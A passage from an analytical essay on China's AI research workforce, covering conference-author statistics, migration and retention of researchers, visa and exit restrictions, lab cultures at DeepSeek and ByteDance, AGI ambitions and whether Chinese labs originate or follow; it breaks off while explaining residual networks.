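The biggest omission from these counts is people who don't publish. American frontier laboratories now keep much of their work secret. An engineer who spent 2025 training the next version of Claude or GPT and submitted nothing to NeurIPS isn't counted, even though that engineer may be closer to AGI than almost anyone who is. Chinese companies release more of their models openly, and The Economist suggested that this culture may encourage their staff to publish. It also noted that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Both effects would make NeurIPS counts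 overstate China's strength.

China's lead of 6.4 percentage points equals about 1,600 of the conference's 25,677 authors. The lead would disappear if American companies employed about 1,600 more unpublished researchers of similar ability than Chinese companies did, which is plausible given the size of the American laboratories.

Google led Carnegie's 2022 ranking of institutions, and Peking University led in 2025, with Tsinghua second. This could be because talent has moved to Chinese universities or because Google has let its staff publish less, and the ranking can't show which. Hindustan Times notes that the sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say this doesn't alter the direction of the results for China and the United States. They may well be right about authors missing from the sample, but their claim is less convincing for people who have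 never published.

Staff lists from the laboratories would be better evidence, and a few exist. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, half the researchers came from China, according to a leaked list. The OpenAI list includes marketing, design and management staff, which probably lowers the share, while Meta's laboratory was small and hand-picked. The two figures differ so much that it is hard to tell whether frontier laboratories depend on Chinese-trained people more or less than the conference data suggest.

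Many of the authors are students, and a doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much as the professor who had the idea for it. Digital Science estimates that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, against about 30% in the West. Those figures cover all AI researchers, not only NeurIPS authors, but if the shares are similar at NeurIPS, China's lead among experienced researchers would be smaller than its overall lead, or might not exist. Today's students would help China much more if AGI took another fifteen years than if experienced teams built it in two or three.

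NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, and the number of authors had grown from 9,617 in 2022. Acceptance is therefore less rare than the word "elite" implies, or than the Carnegie Endowment suggests by calling these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. China has enough people who can do publishable research if a breakthrough needs a large number of them. But if it depends on, say, fifty exceptional people, these percentages wouldn't show whether all of them worked in California.

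### Who stays and who goes back

The historical trend is easier to read than the level, because many of the same flaws were present in earlier years too. An early MacroPolo analysis, which MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* described, found that the number of Chinese AI researchers had increased tenfold in a decade but that most of them lived abroad. The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and the later ones from Carnegie China's study:

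| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 sample had only 675 people, so small differences from that year mean little, but the direction of change is clear. The Economist calculated that if the trend of the past decade continues, leading researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one in 2028. That would require retention, already fairly high, to keep rising, or China's share of graduates to keep growing, so the figure seems more useful as an upper estimate than as a forecast.

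Falling shares can also be misleading, because the number of researchers may still be growing. NeurIPS had 2.7 times as many authors in 2025 as in 2022. If Carnegie's percentages hold for the whole conference, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China roughly quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400.

Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, followed up the 2019 sample to check whether Chinese researchers are leaving America and going home. Of the sample's 675 researchers, 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. The 87% that Zilan Qian cites comes from this research. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies,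 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts.

Because the sample is only 100 people, the true share still in America could reasonably be anywhere between about 79% and 92%, but even 79% would rule out a mass return. That range also fits the older pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for doctorates stayed long term. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping these people was "honestly quite surprising", given the political tension of those years.

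The ten who left were a tenth of the group, but their departure may have a larger effect than that if they include people capable of building a frontier laboratory. Two founded start-ups, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

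The Economist's figures on returns differ from Sheehan and Zhuang's partly because they cover a different group. Of the Chinese NeurIPS authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 12% had returned by 2019 and 28% by 2025. This group includes recent graduates who went home straight after their degrees, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, many of whom had had years to settle. Publication habits may also inflate the 28%, because researchers who become professors in Beijing keep publishing at NeurIPS, while those who join secretive American laboratories stop.

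China's retention of AI researchers has risen mainly because fewer go abroad, and partly because some graduates return. American institutions have kept most of the Chinese researchers they recruited earlier but attract a smaller share of each new generation. The number of Chinese researchers in America can therefore stay large for years after arrivals decline.

On balance, the young researchers whom The Economist interviewed preferred China for its job market, interesting opportunities and closeness to family. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained about long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. The government's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Private employers can pay far more. Ma said that pay in China's AI industry had come fairly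 close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

### Visas and exit permits

American policy has also encouraged people to stay in China. A presidential order from 2020 bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have links to institutions that the American government associates with China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas from 2018, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt the American government had racially profiled them.

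The pressure has continued. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links with institutions in China. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Ma argued in the Washington Post in November 2026 that the United States should revoke the 2020 order because American progress in frontier AI relies heavily on people from China.

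Ma and Yang think American visa rules and better jobs in China have both raised retention, but no one has measured how much each contributed. Their relative importance matters for any forecast because an American government could relax its visa rules within months but could do little to make DeepSeek or Moonshot less appealing to a graduate in Beijing.

China, too, has begun to restrict the movement of AI researchers. In 2025 it advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times' version of the report, noted that Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but that extending this to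 private firms was unusual. Officials decided whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

Beijing also demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. It reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated the deal.

China tightened the rules again in the autumn. On 15 September 2026 it introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). According to InfoCom, the bans can last months or years and apply to people who violate export controls in ways that threaten this security. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report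 of 28 September, based on unnamed sources, that the approval requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Bloomberg also reported that Beijing planned to lengthen the list over time.

These measures could keep some valuable people in China, and later counts would include them as retained even if they wanted to leave. The measures could also discourage researchers abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done very well at bringing talent back but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory who is considering a job in Beijing now has to consider that they might not be able to visit former colleagues or change their mind about the move.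 Bloomberg raised a related risk for China, that ambitious engineers may go abroad early in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to stop.

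## Who works in Chinese AI laboratories and how they are run

A count of conference authors includes people who may never have worked together, whereas a team builds a frontier model. DeepSeek's team is the easiest Chinese one to study because the company publishes long lists of authors with its models.

### DeepSeek's authors

In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart updated the study of these authors by the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Their first edition covered 223 people on five papers. The update covers 356 people on seven, including the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% a year earlier.

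The 85 people without known affiliations make the home-trained share uncertain. It would be 65% if all of them had stayed in China and 41% if none had. The career records are also incomplete. The first edition of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used profiles from OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, so its data may omit foreign degrees that led to no publication. Even so, a large part of DeepSeek's staff has apparently never worked or studied abroad.

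Johnston and Zegart call the 31 people who appear on all seven papers the Key Team. Ten of them have had only Chinese affiliations. If the other 21 all have foreign experience, about 17% of the authors with such experience belong to the Key Team, compared with 7% of those with only Chinese affiliations. That fits Freeman's suspicion that successful Chinese technology ventures have Western-educated people at their core. But being on every paper mainly requires having joined early, and older researchers have had more time to go abroad, so the difference may reflect age more than ability. A foreign affiliation can also be much shorter than a degree.

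The median DeepSeek author now has 681 citations, up from 249 a year earlier, and the median member of the core team has about 1,200, up from roughly 700. High counts usually mean that other researchers found the work useful or felt obliged to cite it. But they are a poor guide to individual skill in a team of this size, because every author gets full credit for every paper. If 200 people sign a paper that collects 400 citations, each of them gains 400, including those who only cleaned the data. One such paper would account for nearly all of the rise in DeepSeek's median, even if nobody's skills had improved. Johnston and Zegart accept that the rise partly reflects how quickly the field adopted DeepSeek's 2025 work, which makes it better evidence about the team than about its individual members.

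Comparisons between companies are harder still. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* compared an average of 1,554 citations for DeepSeek's core team in 2025 with a median of 338 for OpenAI's team. These figures aren't comparable, because a few heavily cited researchers can raise an average far above the median. The median for DeepSeek's whole pool was 249 at the time, lower than OpenAI's. Even if DeepSeek were now ahead, it would mean little, because nobody can cite the best work of a company that keeps it secret.

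Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now produces many frontier researchers who never pass through the United States, and their data support this fairly well. They also conclude that America has a retention problem, because 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure is misleading because everyone in the sample has worked on a DeepSeek paper, so most of them were always likely to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with Chinese researchers who were already in America and found that 87% were still there six years later.

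### Students in core jobs

In late April 2026 a group of mostly American and British writers and AI researchers began a nine-day tour of laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote about it in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects. Kevin Xu wrote about it in his newsletter, Interconnected. A British researcher who was about to join the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wrote a third account, *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in Lingua Sinica. Because all three went on the same trip and met many of the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had visited separately.

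Lambert found that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at all of the laboratories. According to Xu, many of the researchers he met were called interns but were doctoral students who stayed for one or two years and had the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as full-time employees. Their average age was in the mid-twenties, and most came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad. Lambert said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer no internships, and that at Google people worry that interns on its Gemini models will end up far from any real work.

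The laboratories told Xu that language models are so new and change so fast that they see little value in a professor's experience in neighbouring fields, and would rather have raw ability and fresh ideas. Several said that looking for ideas at academic conferences had become a waste of time because papers take too long to appear. Professors benefit when their students work at the companies, because universities lack the computing power for ambitious experiments. The companies have more of it and let students publish the results jointly with their universities.

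Job advertisements independently support the visitors' impression. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared technical vacancies at Chinese and American developers on a single day in June. The American laboratories required an average of 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese ones 1.6. Counting only vacancies that state a figure raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years, which is still much lower. Almost 20% of the open engineering roles in the Chinese data were for campus recruits.

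Some of this gap has little to do with what AI work requires. China's government pushes universities to find jobs for their graduates through campus recruitment, and Wu and colleagues point out that aiming vacancies at new graduates could cause legal problems in the United States. Chinese companies also hire experienced people when they can get them. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, to lead research at Seed, its AI division, and Alibaba has reportedly hired another DeepMind researcher for Qwen, according to *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Awesome Capital.

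Digital Science estimates that 47% of China's AI researchers are students. That seems to be a reason to give the national count less weight, but if those students do core work on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models, the reduction should be smaller, at least for the students the leading companies pick.

### Careful work and quiet researchers

Lambert thinks the culture of Chinese laboratories suits the present way of building language models. A good model depends on hundreds of small improvements to the data, architecture and training code that must work together, so a laboratory must often drop one person's clever idea that doesn't help the whole. He argues that researchers in America advance by speaking up for their own work, which leads to conflicts. He repeats a rumour that internal politics brought down the group behind Meta's Llama models. He also repeats a story, without vouching for it,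 that one laboratory had to pay off a top researcher to stop complaints about an idea left out of the final model.

He found people in China more willing to do unglamorous work and less attached to their own ideas. He adds that students have no habits from earlier phases of AI to unlearn. He calls Chinese laboratories "perfect fast-followers" and says they have plenty of people suited to problems that someone elsewhere has already shown to be solvable.

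He is less sure about research that opens a new field. Leaders at the more academic laboratories told him they wanted to encourage it. Some technical leaders doubted that such research would come soon, because it would require bigger changes to education and incentives than present economic conditions allow. Lingua Sinica reached a similar judgement based on how often the technicians looked to Silicon Valley. They wrote code with Anthropic's Claude Code even though it is blocked in China, and one judged new models by what Western evaluators said about them.

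A researcher who doesn't fight for an idea may care more about the model than about personal credit, or may have learned that arguing with superiors is pointless. The team loses nothing in the first case but may lose an important idea in the second. In 2009, Goertzel noticed that people in Chinese workplaces hesitated to criticise their superiors. Xu hints at something similar when he describes researchers looking on stoically as the head of their laboratory explained, like a strict father, that he releases models openly to keep them honest.

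Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss the social effects of AI to humility. He later edited his article to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage such debates. Their reluctance to discuss social effects proves little about how freely they argue at work about technical matters such as training methods.

A nine-day tour can't settle such questions. Lingua Sinica warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression and that the group usually met only a few people at each company. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms where, Xu wrote, the visitors looked like foreign dignitaries. One person the group had met told The Beijing News anonymously that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. White, who travelled with Lambert, says in *Eight Days in China* that he had already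 been building relationships in China's AI community for several years.

Someone who claimed to work at one of the laboratories Lambert had mentioned replied to his article. This person wrote that the rivalry between Chinese laboratories is real, but that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. The commenter agreed that China's engineering culture helps with execution and fast iteration, but doubted that it would be enough to build superintelligence, which would also need people who think about society, politics and morality. The commenter said these perspectives are often pushed aside by "a pure engineering mindset and also by power". Nobody can check who wrote this, but the commenter was not hosting a visitor and so had less reason to make a good impression.

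### A year at ByteDance

Zhang Chi gave a fuller inside account in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an April 2026 podcast interview. Zhang studied at Zhejiang University, earned a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to Beijing. He joined ByteDance's Seed division in early 2025 and left after about a year for Peking University.

Zhang's team trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check whether a proof is correct. The team aimed for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, partly because it would be good publicity. The model reached silver-medal level in the summer of 2025. After that, Zhang said, the group had to help improve ByteDance's main models at mathematics, and its work became less like research. He got bored because the work was now mostly cleaning data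 and feeding it into existing training methods.

Zhang described pressure that came more from targets than from working hours. Each team leader was responsible for one benchmark, a standard test of a model's abilities, and researchers who could not get close to the scores of the best American models risked a poor evaluation. Zhang thought this produced models that scored well on benchmarks but disappointed in real use. He suspected that other Chinese companies worked the same way, but he had only heard this from friends.

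Otherwise he found the atmosphere "pretty chilled out". People on the mathematics team arrived around 10:30 a.m. and left by 9:30 p.m., with a two-hour break for a nap and a long dinner. They had one group meeting a week. He thought the teams responsible for the released models were under much greater pressure. Xu had a harsher impression of the industry. He met a researcher who kept hosting the visitors for two days despite a fever, and others who worked through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the office.

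Zhang said Google's models were better because of "engineering and scaling", not because its people had some ingenuity that ByteDance lacked. Google was rumoured to be able to train a new model from start to finish in three months, while ByteDance needed half a year, and he attributed much of the difference to chips. He also thought ByteDance's internal tools were far worse than those he had used as an intern at Google. He said many companies relied on distillation because it was quicker than building their own data operation.

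Zhang's account is evidence against the view that Chinese laboratories excel at execution. Lambert saw meticulous work, whereas Zhang saw shortcuts in the data and poor tools. Both may be right, about different companies or different parts of the same one. Zhang worked on one team for one year and left because he was dissatisfied, so his view is probably skewed towards the negative. But unlike the visitors' hosts, he was no longer speaking for a laboratory. The weaknesses he described are also not in individual talent. He thought that companies busy catching up had no time or resources for anything else, and that they would try to hire him if his ideas worked.

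### Chinese graduates in American laboratories

The strongest argument that ability is not the limit comes from outside China. If people who studied at Tsinghua or Peking University build the leading models in California, their Chinese schooling can hardly have left them unable to do so. The best figures are still that 15% of GPT-5's contributors, about 72 people, have a Chinese degree, and that half of Meta's superintelligence researchers came from China. The first figure is based on degrees and the second on origins, so they would differ somewhat even for identical teams. Even 15% is far too high for these people to be rare exceptions.

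According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026), Yao Shunyu graduated from Tsinghua's highly selective Yao Class and went on to Princeton. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and became a core researcher on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Tencent then hired him.

Tsinghua selected Yao before it taught him, and Princeton and OpenAI each selected him again. Selection this severe can produce brilliant emigrants from a population with a low average. Suppose ability follows a normal curve and the emigrants are the best tenth of Chinese graduates. They would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the average Chinese graduate. If the Chinese average were 0.8 standard deviations below the American one, as on Loyalka's exam, the emigrants would still be almost one standard deviation above the average American graduate.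 So their success does not refute the claim that the average Chinese engineer is weaker than the average American one.

Further training is a separate problem for the argument. Someone who spends five years on an American doctorate learns how to choose problems, and perhaps also how to disagree with a supervisor. Joining OpenAI then gives that person experienced colleagues and far more chips than a laboratory in Beijing could offer. The person's work there is a product of all this as well as of a Chinese first degree, so it can't show what he or she would have done without leaving China.

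China's schools and best universities evidently don't destroy the ability to do frontier research, which rules out the most sweeping version of the sceptical claim. But this doesn't establish that enough people with that ability work in China. DeepSeek's 145 home-trained authors are better evidence of that than Chinese graduates at Meta, because they had neither an American doctorate nor an American employer. However, they have shown their ability only on DeepSeek's models, so the value of this evidence depends on how original and advanced those models are.

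People who move from American to Chinese laboratories could in principle provide a cleaner test. If Yao produced original work at OpenAI and then only imitations at Tencent, a lack of talent could not explain the change. A shortage of chips, his new duties as a manager or Tencent's culture still might, and a handful of such careers would not be enough to show which was responsible.

### Rules, targets and who gets to disagree

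Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan made the best-known case for the institutional explanation in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2014. They blamed the political world in which China's schools, universities and businesses have to operate, not a lack of capacity to innovate among the Chinese people. If they were right, an able researcher's good idea would fail because the person deciding on money or promotion had no reason to back it.

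In 2025 the writer Afra Wang interviewed an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, whom she calls H, for *Topology of "China AI"*. H repeated a joke about Geoffrey Hinton, who spent many years working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. According to the joke, someone as good as Hinton would never have risen above professor in China, because the standards for evaluating researchers would not have recognised his work. H also said that senior academicians have the same rank as ministers, which makes it unthinkable to criticise them in public. Chinese teams often announce their results on the social network X because strangers there will tell them when they are wrong.

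Within companies, people complain more about caution and deadlines. Yao has called for more risk-taking and fewer safe, incremental improvements in Chinese research, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). He may have in mind practices like Zhang's benchmark targets. A researcher whose evaluation depends on this year's test scores has little reason to spend the year on an idea that will probably fail. Investors can have the same effect, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has complained that Chinese investors want quick returns.

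One-party rule does not automatically produce any of these habits. Wang, who was also on the spring tour and was the only member of the group who grew up in China, reported in *Mandate of AI* that some laboratories had an open, trusting culture, others were guarded, and one felt like a state-owned enterprise, "bureaucratic, formal, and somewhat old". This much variety under one government suggests that politics alone does not decide how freely people can work, and that founders and managers can do something about the problem without waiting for political reform.

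DeepSeek is the usual example. The visitors found that other Chinese laboratories respected it more than any other competitor, and for most of its existence it had no outside investors and little consumer business. But both H and Wang regarded it as an exception that others could not copy. Few companies start with a hedge fund, a large stock of chips and a founder interested in research. DeepSeek shows that good conditions are possible in China, but one company is not enough to show that they are common.

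Conditions at DeepSeek may be changing too. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference, describes the company as partly state-owned. According to H, it already needed approval from the local Party propaganda department in Hangzhou for public communications. Lambert found no sign that senior officials influenced technical decisions at any laboratory, and H thought officials had learned that controlling a promising industry too tightly would kill it. Travel restrictions like those that reportedly cover some DeepSeek staff suggest tighter control, though they limit whom researchers can meet and may not affect what they work on.

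Long hours are the hardest part of the institutional complaint to assess. Goertzel counted willingness to work them as a strength, and careful engineering does benefit from more time. Exhausted people may be worse at thinking of new methods, but none of these accounts measures this. People in laboratories elsewhere also work long hours, so the hours would explain a difference between the countries only if they were much longer in China or people spent them on different things. Zhang's account supports the second explanation. His own schedule was tolerable, but he returned to a university because he was dissatisfied with the work itself.

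### Whether these laboratories are trying to build AGI

A laboratory that isn't aiming at AGI may be slow to reach it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its engineers. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, published an anonymous essay on whether people in China expected AGI within years and were acting accordingly. The essay was written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, who both defined AGI strictly, as AI that surpasses humans in essentially every relevant kind of thinking.

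The Believer relied mainly on the founders' statements. Liang had said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called it his company's ultimate goal. In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, had also spoken of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI.

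The Skeptic replied that this term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the People's Daily had explained it in roughly that sense a few months later. When the industry ministry funded work under this heading, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. Some business leaders also had doubts. Baidu's Robin Li said nobody knew how to reach AGI, and Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, had retreated from building its own foundation models. The essay concluded that the Skeptic had the better case, above all on government policy, but accepted that some start-up founders were serious.

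The Skeptic doubted that Beijing wanted to pay for DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI. But by May 2026, Wang reported, the lead investor in DeepSeek's new funding round was the state fund that China had created to finance its chip industry, which had never before invested in a large-model company. The investment does not prove that officials share Liang's goal, since they may simply want a strong national company, but it weakens the Skeptic's argument about the lack of government backing.

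Founders also have reasons to talk about AGI other than belief in it. Wang suspected that the term brings prestige and subsidies. H agreed, and could name only Liang as someone in the industry who was truly committed to AGI. He based this on DeepSeek's technical choices. According to H, Liang is certain that AGI must be sparse, with only a small part of the system active at any moment, as in the human brain. DeepSeek has consistently built sparse models.

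On the spring tour, several researchers defined AGI in almost the same words, as the point at which AI could replace them. Their visitors interpreted this differently. Xu heard excitement about whether people could build a machine more capable than themselves. Lingua Sinica took such answers as a sign that the researchers were concerned with practical problems in current models, and not really with AGI. Wang thought the answers sounded prudent, because being replaced was the safest future for a researcher to imagine in front of Westerners who might write everything down. In her view, Chinese companies leave the larger questions about AI's purpose to the state.

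Taken literally, the answer is more ambitious than it sounds. A system that could replace a talented AI researcher would meet most definitions of AGI and could probably speed up the development of its successors. Asia Society likewise found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Like the usual definition, this doesn't require consciousness or godlike powers. Laboratories that want such a system are pursuing AGI even if they rarely talk about superintelligence.

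Some Chinese scientists who do want AGI doubt that language models will lead to it. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* collects their objections to systems that need huge amounts of data to learn narrow tasks. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou describe state-funded institutes that place AI in real environments and let it learn by interacting with them. Zhang's former doctoral supervisor, Zhu Songchun, runs an institute in Beijing that set out to build general AI without relying on ever more data. Zhang said that after ChatGPT appeared, the institute's teams gradually adopted the same kind of model as everyone else. Work on alternatives gives China another chance at a discovery if language models stall, but if they do lead to AGI, that work will have diverted some able people from them.

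The most explicit recent statement of intent came from Yao, Tencent's chief AI scientist. At a company event in Beijing in June 2026, he said his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Leads Tencent's AGI Push As China Expands AI Ambitions*, which drew on CNBC's coverage. Yicai's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* presented his remarks as a reply to people who thought the company had been slow to develop AI. A personal goal is weaker than a commitment by Tencent, but Yao's position makes him better placed than most to act on it.

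Yao said the effort would need basic knowledge, products and exploration at the frontier. He also expected progress in China to come from smaller models that handle basic tasks more consistently, which would suit a messaging company whose customers want cheap, reliable tools. The risk is that the people meant for exploration will end up doing product work, as happened on Zhang's mathematics team at ByteDance.

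## Whether Chinese laboratories invent or follow

The sceptical claim is strongest when it concerns originality. In a CNBC interview in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, but he didn't think Chinese laboratories had yet shown that they could go beyond the frontier with something "like a new transformer" (Neowin, *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*). The transformer is the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use.

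TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis attributed the lack of such advances more to "mindset" than to technological constraints, and granted that China has world-class technical talent. He runs a rival laboratory and uses his own company's invention as the standard of comparison. But because he concedes China's skill, talent and speed, only Chinese inventions could refute his claim, not exam results or counts of conference authors.

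### Gwern, Hsu and the fast follower

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist widely read by people who work on AI, reached a similar view in November 2024, drawing on Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who had just toured China. Larks (2024) reposted the argument almost in full in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern argued that Chinese science has a "mafia"-like culture that rewards safe, easily cited work and discourages bold research, but that it does superb follow-up work once the government sets a clear target. He thought nobody in China would spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiasm from the very top, and expected China to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the result and sell it more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an edited version of the argument,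 put the American lead at one year, or two at most.

This isn't a low opinion of Chinese engineers. A country would need very good ones to reproduce AGI in a year or two.

Gwern had also simplified what Hsu said, as the commenter 1a3orn pointed out. Hsu's "mafia" remark, in a podcast episode he recorded in Shanghai, is about fundamental science, where pay and promotion depend on paper and citation counts and senior professors push their own former students ahead of everyone else. Chinese professors told him that this kept the country from the top level of innovation. Hsu didn't think the problem affected applied science or the building of large experiments, and he saw the same habits spreading in the West. His phrase "quiet confidence", which Gwern took for apathy, described people who expected China to get its AI training done and not fall far behind. In clarifications that someone copied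 into the comments on Larks's post, Hsu added that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, and that China does go after big breakthroughs, "esp. obvious ones".

With that last qualification, part of Gwern's argument still holds. By the time a breakthrough is obvious enough for a bureaucracy to fund, someone else has usually pursued it first. But Hsu's evidence came largely from physics departments, so it is weak evidence about a company like DeepSeek, which doesn't need to promote people by citation count.

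Hsu also said that Yu Min, the physicist behind China's hydrogen bomb, worked out the American design principle without help from spies and may have found a better one, though the details remain secret and the claim is disputed. Yu knew such a bomb was possible, so in one sense he was following, but he still had to invent the mechanism. Chinese laboratories are in a similar position when they try to match an American model whose makers have not disclosed their method.

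OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing how it worked. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025, soon after Gwern wrote. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* said people had wrongly thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter and expected a secretive Manhattan Project instead of open releases. Gwern had correctly said there was no such project. DeepSeek also followed OpenAI very quickly, as Gwern's argument predicts.

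### What Chinese AI leaders say about originality

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the real gap between Chinese and American AI is the difference between originality and imitation, not the one or two years that people talk about. He said China would always be a follower unless that changed. Liang was explaining why his company did basic research, so he had a reason to describe the rest of the industry as imitators.

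Four other prominent figures discussed the question in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and Geopolitechs published an English transcript, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua, had just taken Zhipu AI (Z.ai) public. Yao Shunyu was making his first public appearance for Tencent. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) was the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yang Qiang is known for federated learning, a way for several organisations to train a model together without pooling their private data.

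When asked which company would lead if a new paradigm appeared by 2027, Yao said OpenAI. He also thought it highly likely that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years. Both answers can be right if the leader doesn't have to be the inventor. He reasoned that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Besides chips and paying business customers, he said, China lacked enough people willing to take big risks on new paradigms. He said people preferred certainty, so everyone rushed into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, once it had proved feasible, while unproven areas such as long-term memory got far less investment.

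Lin put more of the blame on compute. He estimated that America had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said OpenAI and others used huge amounts of it for the next generation of research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to deliver current products. In what he called "rich-people innovation", laboratories can waste chips on ideas that fail. "Poor-people innovation" requires them to get as much as they can from their algorithms and hardware, which he thought might turn out to be an advantage. He was much less hopeful than Yao about China taking the lead.

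Tang warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all, and acknowledged a gap in basic research. He was hopeful about researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s, who he thought were far more willing to take risks, and he wanted the government to ease some of the pressure on them to deliver. Yang wanted universities to study questions that companies have no time for, such as how much intelligence a given amount of computation and energy can produce. He was optimistic about China mainly in consumer products, where he expected a repeat of WeChat's success.

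All four had something to gain from asking for more chips, money or patience. Still, they largely accept Hassabis's description of the record, and none of them blames a lack of ability. They disagree with him and with each other about the cause. Lin's explanation can be tested. If a shortage of chips holds Chinese researchers back, they should be original mainly in ways that save chips, whereas a mentality that avoids new ideas should lead to little originality of any kind.

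### Residual networks

The most influential AI invention to come out of China dates from 2015. Neural networks process information in layers, and they learn by passing a correction signal backwards from the last layer to the first. In a deep network the signal fades. If each layer passes on 90% of it, less than 0.003% is left after 100 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, had each block of layers add its result to its input:

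y = x + F(x)

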